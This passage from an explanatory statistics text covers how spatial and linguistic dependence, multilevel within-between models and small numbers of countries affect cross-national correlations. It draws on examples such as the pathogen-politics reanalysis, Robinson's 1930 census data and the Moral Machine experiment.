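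Discarding the differences between regions also makes true correlations harder to detect. With strong spatial dependence, the controls for continent and for the 2,000-kilometre average had less than an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30. Berggren and Bergh's comparisons within cultural clusters may suffer from both leftover dependence and low power. Low power could explain why the gender-equality paradox disappeared within clusters, but leftover dependence can't easily explain it because it mostly creates relations that aren't there.

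Claessens and colleagues recommend using a matrix, a table that gives the proximity of every pair of countries. The regression is then

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + u_i + e_i, \qquad \text{Cov}(u_i,u_j) = \sigma^2 K_{ij}$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the proximity of countries $i$ and $j$, $u_i$ is the part of country $i$'s score that tends to be similar in countries close to it, and $e_i$ is what remains. In an ordinary regression, ten neighbouring countries that are all religious and all disapprove of divorce count as ten confirmations. This model expects neighbours to be alike anyway, so it attributes much of their shared disapproval to $u$. The slope $\beta$ then depends more on whether countries that are close together but differ in religiosity also differ in their views on divorce.

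The model uses countries' latitude and longitude to estimate from the data how quickly similarity fades with distance. In one data set, two countries 1,000 kilometres apart had a correlation of .96 on traditional values, while in another the correlation for economic growth was .42.

For ancestry, the matrix comes from a family tree of the world's languages. If $n_{\text{root}}$ is the longest path from a present-day language back to the root of the tree, and $n_{\text{anc}}$ is the longest path back to the latest common ancestor of languages $j$ and $k$, their proximity is

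$$s_{jk} = \frac{n_{\text{root}}-n_{\text{anc}}}{n_{\text{root}}}$$

If the path lengths were 20 and 5, for example, the proximity would be .75. Languages that share only the root have a proximity of 0. The researchers calculate the proximity of two countries by averaging the proximities of every pair of languages, weighted by the shares of people who speak them. If everyone in one country speaks the first language, and in another country 60% speak the second and 40% speak an unrelated language, the countries' proximity is $.60\times.75$, or .45.

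The geographic model still gave false positives in 23% of the data sets with strong spatial dependence, and neither matrix directly measures ties such as migration, trade or a communist past. But the model kept at least an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30 under spatial dependence, while none of the regional controls did when that dependence was strong.

### Twelve published correlations

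Claessens and colleagues applied the method to 12 statistically significant correlations from the articles they reviewed, six on economic development and six on values. They registered the list before running the new models. Most of the correlations weakened, some by as much as half. For six of the 12, the 95% interval now included zero, which means the data are compatible with no association.

Four of those six were about economic development and two were about values, so four of the six value correlations survived. That is better than one would expect in a field where only 8% of leading articles control for the problem. The two that failed aren't necessarily false. Some of the analyses had only 28 countries, too few to rule out a moderate relation, and Claessens and colleagues mostly reanalysed simple correlations, without the control variables that the original articles added later. They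 say they can't reject the original claims outright. The 12 also weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't show that half of all published cross-national correlations are spurious.

### Pathogens and politics

One of the six value correlations linked individualism to infectious disease. According to the underlying theory, people build up immunity to local diseases but remain vulnerable to those that outsiders carry. Conforming, obeying and avoiding strangers would therefore be an advantage in places with many pathogens, and over time whole societies there would become more collectivist, religious and authoritarian. Supporters of the theory have cited correlations across countries as evidence.

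Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, retested these correlations in up to 50 countries, using matrices to correct for both distance and language. Before the correction, seven of the eight cultural traits they examined were correlated with both current and historical disease. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much of each slope remained afterward.

| Trait | Slope remaining, current disease | Slope remaining, historical disease |
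|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | 95% | 101% |
| Religiosity | 80% | 113% |
| Individualism | 64% | 61% |
| Language diversity | 92% | 72% |
| Openness to casual sex | 92% | 81% |
| Authoritarianism | 72% | 51% |
| Democracy | 74% | 7% |

The correction nearly wiped out the relation between democracy and historical disease, but left traditionalism untouched. So a researcher can't allow for non-independence by knocking a fixed amount off every correlation. (The increase for religiosity comes with a t-statistic of 91, which is hard to believe from at most 50 countries and may be a fault in the fit.)

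Bromham and colleagues then tested whether disease still predicted each trait after controlling for a country's other traits. It no longer predicted democracy, authoritarianism, language diversity or attitudes to casual sex, so they dropped all four. This step is more debatable, because disease might make societies less democratic by making them more traditional. If so, controlling for traditionalism would break Pearl's rule against using consequences of the cause as controls.

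The remaining traits were religiosity, traditionalism and collectivism. The number of bird and mammal species in a country predicted traditionalism better than disease did, and latitude better predicted religiosity and collectivism. The number of species is unlikely to make a society traditional. Bromham and colleagues accept that disease might still be the cause, since species counts may be more accurate than disease statistics and so better reflect the true number of parasites. But if disease predicts these traits no better than species counts or latitude, the correlations between countries give no particular reason to believe the theory.

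### Failing before the ecological fallacy

None of these failures is an ecological fallacy. The pathogen theory is partly about individuals, who are supposed to become warier of strangers where disease is common. To support that claim with country data, researchers have to show that the correlation isn't just the result of neighbouring and related countries being alike, that disease explains it better than latitude does, and that it holds among people as well as countries. Only the last step risks the ecological fallacy. The link between democracy and historical disease failed at the first step, as a claim about countries.

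Interviewing 10,000 people per country instead of 1,000 makes each country's average more precise, but it doesn't make neighbors such as Belgium and the Netherlands independent data points. Counting pairs of countries doesn't solve this problem either. The 903 pairs in the study of language models' internal representations came from only 43 countries, each of which appeared in 42 pairs.

The correction also can't turn a correlation between countries into evidence about individual people. A correlation that disappears after the correction can still be an accurate description of the countries. If more religious countries are less accepting of divorce, that remains true whatever the cause, and someone who only wants to describe today's countries doesn't need the correction.

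Researchers who have individual answers can avoid much of the problem by comparing people within the same country, since everyone in Jordan, for example, has the same neighbouring countries. The problem returns as soon as they compare results across countries. If religious people are less accepting of divorce than their compatriots in each of ten neighbouring countries with a common history, that is weaker evidence of a general human pattern than the same result in ten unrelated countries.

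## How multilevel models separate people from countries

Comparing people only with their compatriots removes the influence of anything the whole country shares. This works for questions about individuals, but it can't show whether living in a religious country makes someone less accepting of divorce, whatever their own beliefs. A multilevel model is a regression that groups people by country and can estimate together how a person's acceptance of divorce is related to their own religiosity and to their country's.

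### Building the model

The simplest version has no predictors. The answer of person $i$ in country $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = a + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $a$ is the overall mean, $u_j$ is the distance from that mean to the country's average, and $e_{ij}$ is the distance from the country's average to the person. The variance of $u_j$ divided by the total variance is the between-country share.

An analyst could estimate each $u_j$ separately, as if one country's average told us nothing about another's. A multilevel model instead assumes that they all come from one bell-shaped distribution and estimates its width. This pulls the estimates for countries with few respondents towards the overall mean. If $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $u_j$ and $e_{ij}$, and $n_j$ people answered, the estimate keeps this fraction of the distance in the raw data:

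$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/n_j}$$

A multilevel model estimates a country's average by adjusting its sample average toward the average across all countries. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, the country's own sample average gets over 99% of the weight with 1,000 respondents and 69% with 20. The adjustment therefore hardly matters for a national average from the World Values Survey, though it would matter for a small group within a country.

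Now add a predictor such as religiosity, and split it in two:

$$y_{ij} = a + b_w(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j) + b_b\,\bar{x}_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

The first part, $x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j$, is how much more religious a person is than their average compatriot, and $b_w$ is the slope among people in the same country. The second part is the country's average religiosity, and $b_b$ is the slope across countries. The remainder, $u_j$, is whatever makes the country unusual for its level of religiosity. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) recommends this model, called the within-between model, as the starting point for every multilevel analysis.

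The contextual effect is the difference that living in a more religious country makes for equally religious people. It equals the slope across countries minus the individual slope, $b_b-b_w$. Analysts can estimate it directly by putting $x_{ij}$ into the model in place of $x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j$. The coefficient of $\bar{x}_j$ then becomes the contextual effect, while the fit and $b_w$ stay the same.

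Researchers can easily mistake $b_b$ for the contextual effect. Allison (2017), in *Using “Between-Within” Models to Estimate Contextual Effects*, describes a project by Paula England and Eman Abdelhadi on women's employment in about 50 countries. They wanted to know whether the coefficient for a country's proportion of Muslims showed the effect of living in a more Muslim country, regardless of whether the woman herself is Muslim. Allison, who teaches these models, writes that the question "stumped me at first". The coefficient doesn't show that effect alone, because $b_b$ also includes the difference that comes from more of the women being Muslim.

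### The two-country survey

The invented survey that illustrated Simpson's paradox gives simple numbers. Score religion as 1 or 0 and acceptance as 1 or 0.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Within-country slope | .30 − .20 in A, .70 − .60 in B | +.10 |
| Between-country slope | (.28 − .62) / (.80 − .20) | −.57 |
| Contextual effect | −.57 − .10 | −.67 |

The between-country slope is −57 points, the same as in Goodman's regression. Goodman's method treats this slope as the difference between religious and non-religious people, but in the multilevel model it describes the difference between countries, and $b_w$ describes the difference between religious and non-religious people within a country. The contextual effect of −.67 compares an entirely religious country with one that has no religious people. A and B differ by only .60 in their share of religious people, so people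 in A are 40 points less accepting than people in B with the same religious status (.60 × −.67 = −.40).

Two countries are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for an estimate. They leave no variation for $u_j$ to capture, and any other difference between A and B, such as income or divorce law, would explain the 40 points equally well.

The survey also shows what happens when an analyst skips the split. An ordinary regression on all 2,000 respondents gives a weighted average of the two slopes, where the weight on the between-country slope is the between-country share of religion, .36 here:

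$$.64\times .10 + .36\times(-.567) = -.14$$

That is the 14-point difference in the pooled table. A multilevel model that has country intercepts but doesn't split religiosity into within-country and between-country parts also mixes the two slopes, but weights each by its precision. Since value surveys have many people and few countries, the result tends to be much closer to the within-country slope. Two common analyses of the same answers can therefore disagree. Bell and colleagues warn that such mixtures have little substantive meaning. If a test shows no clear difference between $b_w$ and $b_b$, combining them is reasonable and gives a more precise estimate.

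In real data, the pattern across groups sometimes matches the pattern within them and sometimes differs. According to Bell and colleagues, richer American states tend to elect Democrats, while richer voters within a state tend to support Republicans. In Fairbrother's cross-national study of environmental attitudes, political trust went with more support for environmental protection both across countries and among people within them.

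### When the relation differs by country

The model so far has one $b_w$ for every country. Religion may well matter more for views on divorce in Poland than in Japan, and a random slope allows for this:

$$y_{ij} = a + (b_w+v_j)(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j) + b_b\,\bar{x}_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $b_w$ is the average slope and $v_j$ is how far country $j$'s slope is from that average. Suppose religiosity and acceptance of divorce both have a standard deviation of 1 within countries, the average slope is −.30, and the slopes have a standard deviation of .15. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 95% of countries have slopes between −.60 and 0, and in about 2% more religious people are more accepting of divorce. A survey of 60 countries would probably include one or two such countries.

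Ignoring this variation makes the average slope look far too certain. With 1,000 people in each of 60 countries, a model with a single slope would give a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of about .004. But the variation in slopes across only 60 countries is enough to produce a standard error of $.15/\sqrt{60}$, or .019. Interviewing more people per country wouldn't reduce it. In simulations, Bell and colleagues also found that standard errors were too small whenever slopes varied but the model used a single slope.

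A random slope shows that countries differ without explaining why. A cross-level interaction tests whether some national condition $z_j$, such as income or average religiosity, accounts for the differences, by letting the slope depend on it:

$$\text{slope in country } j = b_w + c\,z_j + v_j$$

*Morality in Context* (Storm, 2016) used European Values Study answers from 48 countries between 1981 and 2008 to study two kinds of moral values: personal autonomy versus tradition, and self-interest versus social norms. People's own religiosity was more strongly related to their moral values in more religious countries.

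World Values Survey answers from 2010 to 2014 seem to show the opposite, with religiosity lowering approval of premarital sex more in richer countries, which are generally less religious. The results needn't conflict, since the countries and questions differ. The fixed ends of the answer scale may also partly explain the weaker effect in poorer countries, because religiosity can't lower approval much where almost everyone already chooses "never justifiable". An analyst could easily mistake this limit of the scale for evidence that religion matters less in poor countries.

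### Robinson's census data again

Robinson compared correlations across individuals with correlations across states, but did not put people and states into one model. Subramanian and colleagues did so for the same 1930 census, dividing people into native-born white, foreign-born white and Black. Illiteracy is a yes-or-no outcome, so they modelled its log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being illiterate divided by the chance of being literate. At the state level, the predictor was whether the state had Jim Crow laws on education. For Black and native-born white residents, the core of such a model is

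$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\text{Black} + c\,\text{law} + d\,(\text{Black}\times\text{law}) + u_{\text{state}}$$

The difference associated with the law is $c$ for white residents and $c+d$ for Black residents, so $d$ is a cross-level interaction. According to Harvard Medical School's account of the reanalysis, states with legal segregation had higher illiteracy in both groups, and the effect was stronger for Black people.

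Illiteracy rates differed greatly between states, and the states' mix of racial and nativity groups could not explain the differences. Illiteracy varied most between states among native-born white people and least among foreign-born white people. Once Subramanian and colleagues adjusted for state, the association between a person's group and illiteracy became considerably weaker. So part of the apparent relation between race and illiteracy among individuals came from where people lived and the kind of schools available there.

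Robinson could have seen this. The individual figures in his 1950 paper come from page 1219 of the census report, which lists illiteracy by race for each state two pages later. Nancy Krieger, one of the researchers on the reanalysis, links the omission and the paper's warm reception to the early Cold War, when American academics who questioned individualistic assumptions could lose funding or their jobs. The political climate may explain why readers liked the conclusion, but it doesn't affect the calculations, which Subramanian calls "flawless".

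Subramanian and colleagues argue that studying individuals without their context is as dangerous as the ecological fallacy, and they call it the individualistic fallacy. They use the term both for inferring a relation among groups from one among individuals and for describing a relation among individuals as if it had nothing to do with where they live. Robinson's correlation of .203 correctly describes Americans in 1930. But someone who took it as a fixed fact about race that would be the same in a country with equal schools would be making a claim about context without having studied it.

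The estimate for the laws is harder to interpret. The states that segregated schools by law were mostly in the South, and they differed from the rest in wealth, farming and spending on schools. Higher illiteracy among their white residents could mean that segregation damaged white schooling too, or just that these states had bad schools. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues note in *Response* (2009) that a critic, Oakes, added individuals' socio-economic information and got the same finding. This makes it less likely that differences between residents explain the finding, but other differences between states still could.

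### How many countries are enough

A survey of a thousand Jordanians gives a thousand values of personal religiosity but only one value of Jordan's national income. Bryan and Jenkins show why this matters in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects* by splitting the calculation into two steps. The first step regresses the answers on personal characteristics, with a separate intercept for each country. The second regresses those intercepts on the national characteristic, so it has only as many cases as there are countries, however many people answered.

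One simulation study used data modelled on European women's working hours and employment, with 1,000 people per country and between 5 and 100 countries. In the model of working hours, estimates for personal characteristics were right on average and precise even with five countries. The coefficient for public spending on childcare, a national characteristic, was also right on average but varied greatly from one simulated data set to the next. The models also underestimated the variation between countries when there were few of them, by 8% for hours and over 30% for employment with only five.

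As a rough guide, Bryan and Jenkins suggest at least 25 countries for ordinary scales and 30 for yes-or-no outcomes. They add that no number is "magic" and that models with several national predictors or cross-level interactions need more. This was a problem for much of the research they had in mind, which often used about 25 European countries or fewer. The World Values Survey covers more countries, but a model with six additional national predictors may still have too few.

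Much of the false confidence comes from software that calculates margins of error as if the number of countries were large. In later simulations, the intervals were accurate with as few as five countries when researchers used a better method for estimating the variation between countries and replaced the normal distribution with a $t$-distribution. Bryan and Jenkins had already used that estimation method for working hours. The $t$-distribution's degrees of freedom are the number of countries, minus the number of national predictors, minus one. With ten countries and one predictor, there are eight degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval is 18% wider because it extends 2.31 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. These simulations used simpler data than Bryan and Jenkins did, so the correction may work less well in practice.

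With few countries, even an accurate interval can be too wide to be useful. A simple correlation between two national figures must be at least .88 with five countries, .40 with 25 and .25 with 60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These thresholds and the usual multilevel model both assume that countries are independent cases. The model treats the $u_j$ of Norway and Sweden as unrelated unless the analyst adds something like a proximity matrix.

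### Omitted causes and false contextual effects

Omitted causes can affect the two slopes differently. A cause that shifts everyone's answers in a country by the same amount, such as a communist past, does not distort $b_w$, because it shifts the country's average equally. Personal causes such as age can still distort $b_w$.

The between-country slope has no such protection. If religious countries are also poorer, and poverty makes people less accepting, both $b_b$ and the contextual effect will include some of the effect of poverty. An analyst can control for national income, communism and divorce law, but each added variable uses up a degree of freedom when there are few countries to begin with, and there is always another possible confounder.

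Bell and colleagues point out that "effect" in the names of these coefficients doesn't have to mean a causal effect. They also defend estimating the country-level relation as a stand-in for unmeasured social processes. This is fair as long as the conclusion isn't worded as a causal claim. The model can support the description that equally religious people are less accepting in more religious countries. Predicting that moving to a more religious country would make someone less accepting also requires that people don't choose countries for reasons connected with their values. Epidemiologists have had the same argument about neighbourhoods. Replying to a critique by Oakes, Diez Roux (2004) agrees in *Estimating neighborhood health effects* that the evidence linking neighbourhoods to health is limited and has many methodological problems.

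Noise in the measurement of religiosity can produce a contextual effect where none exists. Suppose the slope of acceptance on religiosity is −.30 among both people and countries, so context makes no difference. If 40% of the variation in measured religiosity within countries is noise, the estimated within-country slope shrinks to $.60\times(-.30)$, or −.18. The country averages contain hardly any noise, so the between-country slope stays at −.30. Subtracting the within-country slope from the between-country slope gives a contextual effect of −.12 that comes entirely from measurement noise. This is a greater concern when researchers measure religiosity with one question than when they use ten.

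A multilevel model still requires measurement invariance. A translation that lowers every answer in one country by the same amount distorts $b_b$ but not $b_w$. If the questions pick up an attitude only half as strongly in some countries, the slopes there will be about half as steep. This difference will appear in the model as a random slope, or as a cross-level interaction if those countries are also poorer.

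### Following countries over time

Repeated surveys offer a way round some of the omitted causes. With several waves, the model can compare a country with itself. Let $t$ stand for the wave, $\bar{x}_{jt}$ for a country's average in that wave and $\bar{x}_j$ for its average over all waves:

$$y_{ijt} = a + b_w(x_{ijt}-\bar{x}_{jt}) + b_t(\bar{x}_{jt}-\bar{x}_j) + b_b\,\bar{x}_j + u_j + v_{jt} + e_{ijt}$$

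The new coefficient, $b_t$, shows whether a country's answers change when its own average rises or falls. National differences that are the same in every wave, such as a colonial past or the language of the questionnaire, can't distort it.

A relationship within a country over time may differ from the one between countries. Bell and colleagues cite a study by Schmidt-Catran in which Europeans wanted more redistribution of income when inequality in their country was above its usual level. People in countries that were always more unequal did not generally want more redistribution. Data from a single survey wave would have suggested that inequality has little to do with demands for redistribution.

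In a study that PsyPost describes, Roberts used data on both individuals and whole countries to test whether modern life makes people less religious. One data set covered 476,758 people in 101 countries, and another covered 96 countries. She looked first at individuals and found that security, education and city life were only weakly associated with lower religiosity. That result alone would not have refuted the theory, since a secure society might make its rich and poor members less religious to the same extent. Roberts therefore also examined how whole countries changed over time, and concluded that modern conditions are not the cause of the decline in religiosity.

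Other things may change at the same time between waves. A recession, for example, may raise inequality and also bring in a new government, and the survey company or question wording may change too. The World Values Survey normally interviews new people in each wave, so it tracks countries over time, not individuals. If acceptance of divorce rises by 10 points, the data can't directly show how much of the rise came from people changing their minds and how much from young people replacing old ones.

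Countries may also respond differently to the same change, so the earlier warning about random slopes applies here too. An influential political science study claimed that countries lower their tariffs as they become more democratic. In a reanalysis, a model with one slope for all countries gave an estimate of −.227 with a standard error of .086. With random slopes, the estimate was −.143 with a standard error of .187, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Much of the original relation came from Bangladesh.

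### Comparing regions of one country

Another option is to compare regions within one country. They usually share a national government and often a language, so there are fewer rival explanations for differences between their averages. When they share a language, translation can't account for those differences.

In *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?*, Milfont, Thomson and Yuki (2020) compared relational mobility, or how much freedom people have to choose and leave their friends and partners, across Brazil. An earlier project had measured it in 39 societies and found that 9% of the variation was between countries. Milfont and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 7,343 people from all 27 Brazilian states (counting the Federal District). They first confirmed that the scale worked the same way in every state, then found that scores were uniform across states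 and regions. In a smaller first study, the averages for the five main regions ranged only from 4.34 to 4.42 on a six-point scale.

This supports treating Brazil as one unit for relational mobility, although the respondents were mostly young women with Facebook accounts, who may be more alike than Brazilians in general. It doesn't show how much attitudes to sex or religion vary within Brazil, and they may well vary more than relational mobility does.

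When regions don't differ, researchers also have no regional variation to explain. Milfont and colleagues found that higher relational mobility was associated with more intimacy and self-disclosure between close friends, as it had been across societies. But the states hardly differed, so this result mainly describes individuals who see more choice around them and can't show what effect living in a more mobile state would have.

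Regional comparisons are more useful where regions do differ. Milfont and colleagues describe a study of 11 Japanese regions that used people's average time with their current employer as a proxy for how settled their relationships were. Self-esteem and happiness were more closely related in regions where people changed jobs more often. This is a cross-level interaction within one country, so differences between national governments can't explain it. But the study has only 11 regional cases, and no comparison within Japan can show the effect of anything that is the same throughout the country, such as a national divorce law.

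## The Moral Machine and its country-level correlations

The Moral Machine's best-known results are correlations between country-level figures, but several of its researchers' explanations for them are about individuals. The project also collected individual decisions from more countries than the World Values Survey has ever covered, so its data seem well suited to distinguishing individual-level patterns from country-level ones.

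### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine website went online in June 2016 and asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and a different group of characters died in each case. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* covers 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made by December 2017.

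Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six preferences twice each: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the unfit, and high status over low status. The site tested three more preferences, for a total of nine, by randomly varying whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

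The researchers measured each preference as a gap between two probabilities, such as the probability of sparing the young minus the probability of sparing the old. One group always survives, so if participants spare the young in a share $p$ of these decisions, the gap is

$$p-(1-p) = 2p-1$$

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. The gap for age was .49, so participants spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The gap for letting the car stay on course was only .06, so they chose that option 53% of the time.

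The Moral Machine chose the characters in its dilemmas at random, so it gives good evidence that a character's age changes people's decisions. Its comparisons between countries are observational, like those from an ordinary survey, because people were not randomly assigned to countries.

The participants were also people who found the website and chose to play. The site inferred their country from their internet address. Most of those who filled in an optional survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers acknowledge this and write that policymakers "should not embrace our data as the final word on societal preferences".

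"The Moral Machine Experiment" calculated the nine gaps for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar gaps into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some former French territories. Preferences for young and high-status characters were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.

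The clusters partly match the cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map. With nine clusters instead of three, about 59% of countries belonged to the most common zone in their cluster, according to the supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment*. Random groupings matched the zones much less well, so chance alone does not explain the match, but many countries were grouped with others that the map would not suggest.

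### Seven correlations

The researchers then compared the gaps with other national statistics using Spearman's ρ, which measures the correlation between two rankings. A ρ of .50 means that countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank fairly high on the other.

| National figure | Moral Machine result | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede) | Sparing more lives | .50 | 87 |
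| Individualism (Hofstede) | Sparing the young | .43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | .30 | 122 |
| National income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | .34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Sparing high-status characters | .41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | .29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the American gaps | .49 | 72 |

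The last correlation compares each country's cultural distance from the United States with its distance from the United States across all nine Moral Machine gaps. Cultural distance comes from World Values Survey answers and uses the same sort of index that White and colleagues used to compare religious groups. Countries whose survey answers resemble American ones tend to have Moral Machine results similar to American ones too, which suggests that the website measured something real despite its unusual sample. But two countries could be equally far from the United States and still have little in common with each other.

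The researchers suggest that the split over individualism "may prove an important obstacle for universal machine ethics". A correlation can't show how large the obstacle is, because it describes the order of countries and not how far apart they are. The gaps for sparing more lives run from roughly .4 to .6, so participants in every country tended to spare the larger group, choosing it about 70% of the time in some countries and 80% in others.

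Some of that difference may come from careless clicking. If a share $c$ of decisions is random, every gap shrinks to $(1-c)$ times its true size. Two countries with a true gap of .55 would show gaps of .52 and .41 if 5% of clicks were random in one and 25% in the other. Individualism correlates with all three of the strongest preferences (.47 for sparing humans), as it would if participants in individualist countries paid more attention or recognised the characters more easily. The supplement also reports larger gaps when participants opened a written description of the scene. But noise can't explain everything, because the preference for high-status characters is weaker in countries with a stronger rule of law (ρ = −.30), where noise should be lower if anything.

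The countries are also not independent cases. The supplement reports a correlation of .58 between a country's genetic distance from the United States and its distance from the United States on the Moral Machine. The researchers take this as a sign that shared ancestry shapes moral preferences. If they are right, the published tests overstate the significance of the results.

### From unequal countries to people who accept inequality

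The clearest inference from countries to individuals concerns inequality. "The Moral Machine experiment" reports that "those from countries with less economic equality" also treat the rich and poor less equally in the game, and suggests that the reason may be "regular encounters with inequality seeping into people's moral preferences".

The first statement is accurate if "those" means participants on average. The gaps for status run from about .2 to .5. In a country at the bottom of that range, participants spare the executive over the homeless person 60% of the time, and at the top they do so 75% of the time. Take one decision at random from each country. There is a 30% chance that only the participant from the second country spares the executive, a 15% chance that only the participant from the first does, and a 55% chance that they choose alike. Under 3% of the variation in these decisions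 lies between the two countries, even though they are at opposite ends of the range. (Single decisions are noisy, so the share for people's settled views would be higher.)

The second statement is about what happens to a person who keeps seeing inequality. The correlation uses the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality across a whole country. Within Brazil, for example, it can't correlate with people's choices, because it is the same for everyone. To get from the country correlation to the psychological explanation, a researcher has to move from countries to individuals and also replace national inequality with a variable that differs between individuals, such as how often they encounter inequality. The Moral Machine had no question about this.

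Other explanations fit the correlation equally well. The researchers themselves suggest that egalitarian norms may affect both how much inequality a country tolerates and how its people play the game. If so, the norms could produce the correlation even if seeing inequality changed no one's mind.

The supplement offers another explanation. People of high status may be over-represented in the sample, "especially in countries with high income inequality". If wealthy people favour executives everywhere, and participants from unequal countries are wealthier relative to their populations, the correlation could appear even if the populations as a whole did not differ. When the researchers adjusted their American sample to match the population's mix of age, sex, income and education, most results hardly changed. But they note that checking the country comparisons would require the same work for the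 other 129 countries.

Latin America may also account for much of the correlation. Its countries are among the most unequal in the world and belong to the cluster with the strongest preference for high-status characters. They also share languages, a religion and a colonial history, any of which might affect how people see an executive and a homeless person. Recalculating the correlation without Latin America, or with a proximity matrix, would show how much of it depends on the region.

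The researchers report that their results hold after controlling for several other national characteristics. This makes some rival explanations less likely, but the controls can't correct for who chose to visit the website. The correlation does show that, on average, participants from more unequal countries favoured executives more.

### What 492,921 people said about themselves

The Moral Machine also has some evidence about individuals, from an optional survey in which 492,921 participants gave their age, sex, education, income, and political and religious views. *The Moral Machine experiment* reports that none of these six characteristics had a sizable effect on any of the nine preferences, and that no group reversed a preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, but women did so more. The researchers conclude that these individual differences matter for theory but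 are "not essential information for policymakers".

That conclusion depends partly on the units, which seem to be wrong in print. The published article reports that men are 0.06% less inclined to spare female characters, and the accepted manuscript of *The Moral Machine experiment* gives the difference as "0.06 percentage point". But according to the supplement, the regression scored each decision as 1 if the participant made the generally preferred choice and 0 if not. On that scale, a coefficient of .06 is 6 percentage points, a hundred times the manuscript's figure.

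A 6-point change in the share of decisions, $p$, changes the gap by 12 points, because the gap is $2p-1$. According to the supplement, participants in countries one standard deviation higher on rule of law had a gap 3.4 points larger for sparing people who cross legally. The comparison is rough because these are different preferences, but if a 3.4-point difference should interest policymakers, a 12-point difference probably should too.

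Whether wealthy participants could have produced the inequality correlation depends on how strongly income affects decisions. The researchers say only that every coefficient was below .10 and that sex and religiosity had the most notable effects. If one standard deviation of income raised the share of decisions that spare the executive by 2 points, a country whose participants were a full standard deviation richer than another's would have a gap only .04 larger, which is small compared with the range of .3 across countries. If the coefficient were close to .10, the gap would be nearly .20 larger, and wealthy participants could explain much of the pattern.

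Even a small coefficient on income would not be quite conclusive, because the Moral Machine survey recorded income in the same dollar brackets worldwide. Someone who earns $15,000 a year may have high status in Pakistan and low status in Norway, but the regression treats the two cases as equal. A better test would measure each person's income relative to others in their country.

Nor would a small effect of income refute the idea that encounters with inequality change people's preferences. Rich and poor people in an unequal city may see the same beggars outside the same offices, and both may come to value executives more. To test that, researchers would have to ask participants how much inequality they see in daily life and how acceptable they find it. If $x_{ij}$ is the answer of person $i$ in country $j$, and $G_j$ is the country's Gini coefficient, a multilevel model for the chance of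 sparing the executive would be

$$P_{ij} = a + b_w(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j) + b_b\,\bar{x}_j + g\,G_j + u_j$$

If the explanation is right, $b_w$ should be positive, meaning that people who see more inequality than their compatriots favour the executive more. The remaining relation with national inequality, $g$, should also shrink once the model includes the inequality people see. If $b_w$ were close to zero, personal encounters would be a poor explanation, but national norms could still be a good one, since they may affect all compatriots alike.

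One session includes only two dilemmas about status, apart from the random one, so it can't reliably show how much any one person favours executives. The model avoids this problem by pooling thousands of people's decisions. Researchers could also make a start with the existing data, because the site recorded participants' approximate locations and income inequality differs between regions of large countries. If participants in the more unequal American states favoured executives more, Latin American history and the translation of the website couldn't explain this, but differences between the people who took part in each state still could.

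### Trolley problems and changing friends

The same website had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one. In Switch, he can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the car saves them only because it hits one person and stops. In Footbridge, he has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the car.

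*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people. In every country, participants were most willing to make the sacrifice in Switch (81% in the average country), then in Loop (72%), and least willing in Footbridge (51%). This finding doesn't depend on treating countries as independent the way a correlation does, because it compares dilemmas rather than countries.

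However, the order of the averages doesn't show how many individuals follow it. In a country with the average percentages, the share who would sacrifice someone in Switch but not in Footbridge must be between 30% and 49%, and the share with the opposite pattern could be from 0% to 19%. Because every participant answered all three dilemmas, researchers can count how many people gave each pattern of answers.

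Awad and colleagues also wanted to explain why people in some countries were more willing to sacrifice one life to save several. They focused on relational mobility, the freedom to change friends and partners, which Milfont and colleagues measured in Brazil. Earlier experiments had found that people trust someone less if that person would make the sacrifice. Losing friends' trust does more harm where new friends are hard to find, so people there might keep their support for the sacrifice to themselves, or might come to find it unthinkable.

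Relational mobility scores were available for 23 of the countries, and their correlations with willingness to sacrifice were .67 for Switch, .56 for Loop and .64 for Footbridge. These correlations remained after controls for individualism, national income and religiosity. They were driven mostly by Asian countries, among which the correlations were as high as .95. The reported significance levels imply that there were only six Asian countries, so the 95% confidence interval for Loop among them runs from .05 to .98.

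The explanation is about individuals who worry about what their friends will think. But the mobility scores came from a separate survey of other people, so no user's view of their own social world could be matched with their trolley decisions. As Awad and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation also assumes that sacrificing someone makes a bad impression in places with low mobility, while the experiments on trust all took place in Western countries with high mobility. The website's users were also unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 36% were college-educated men under 32.

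### The reanalysis and the reply

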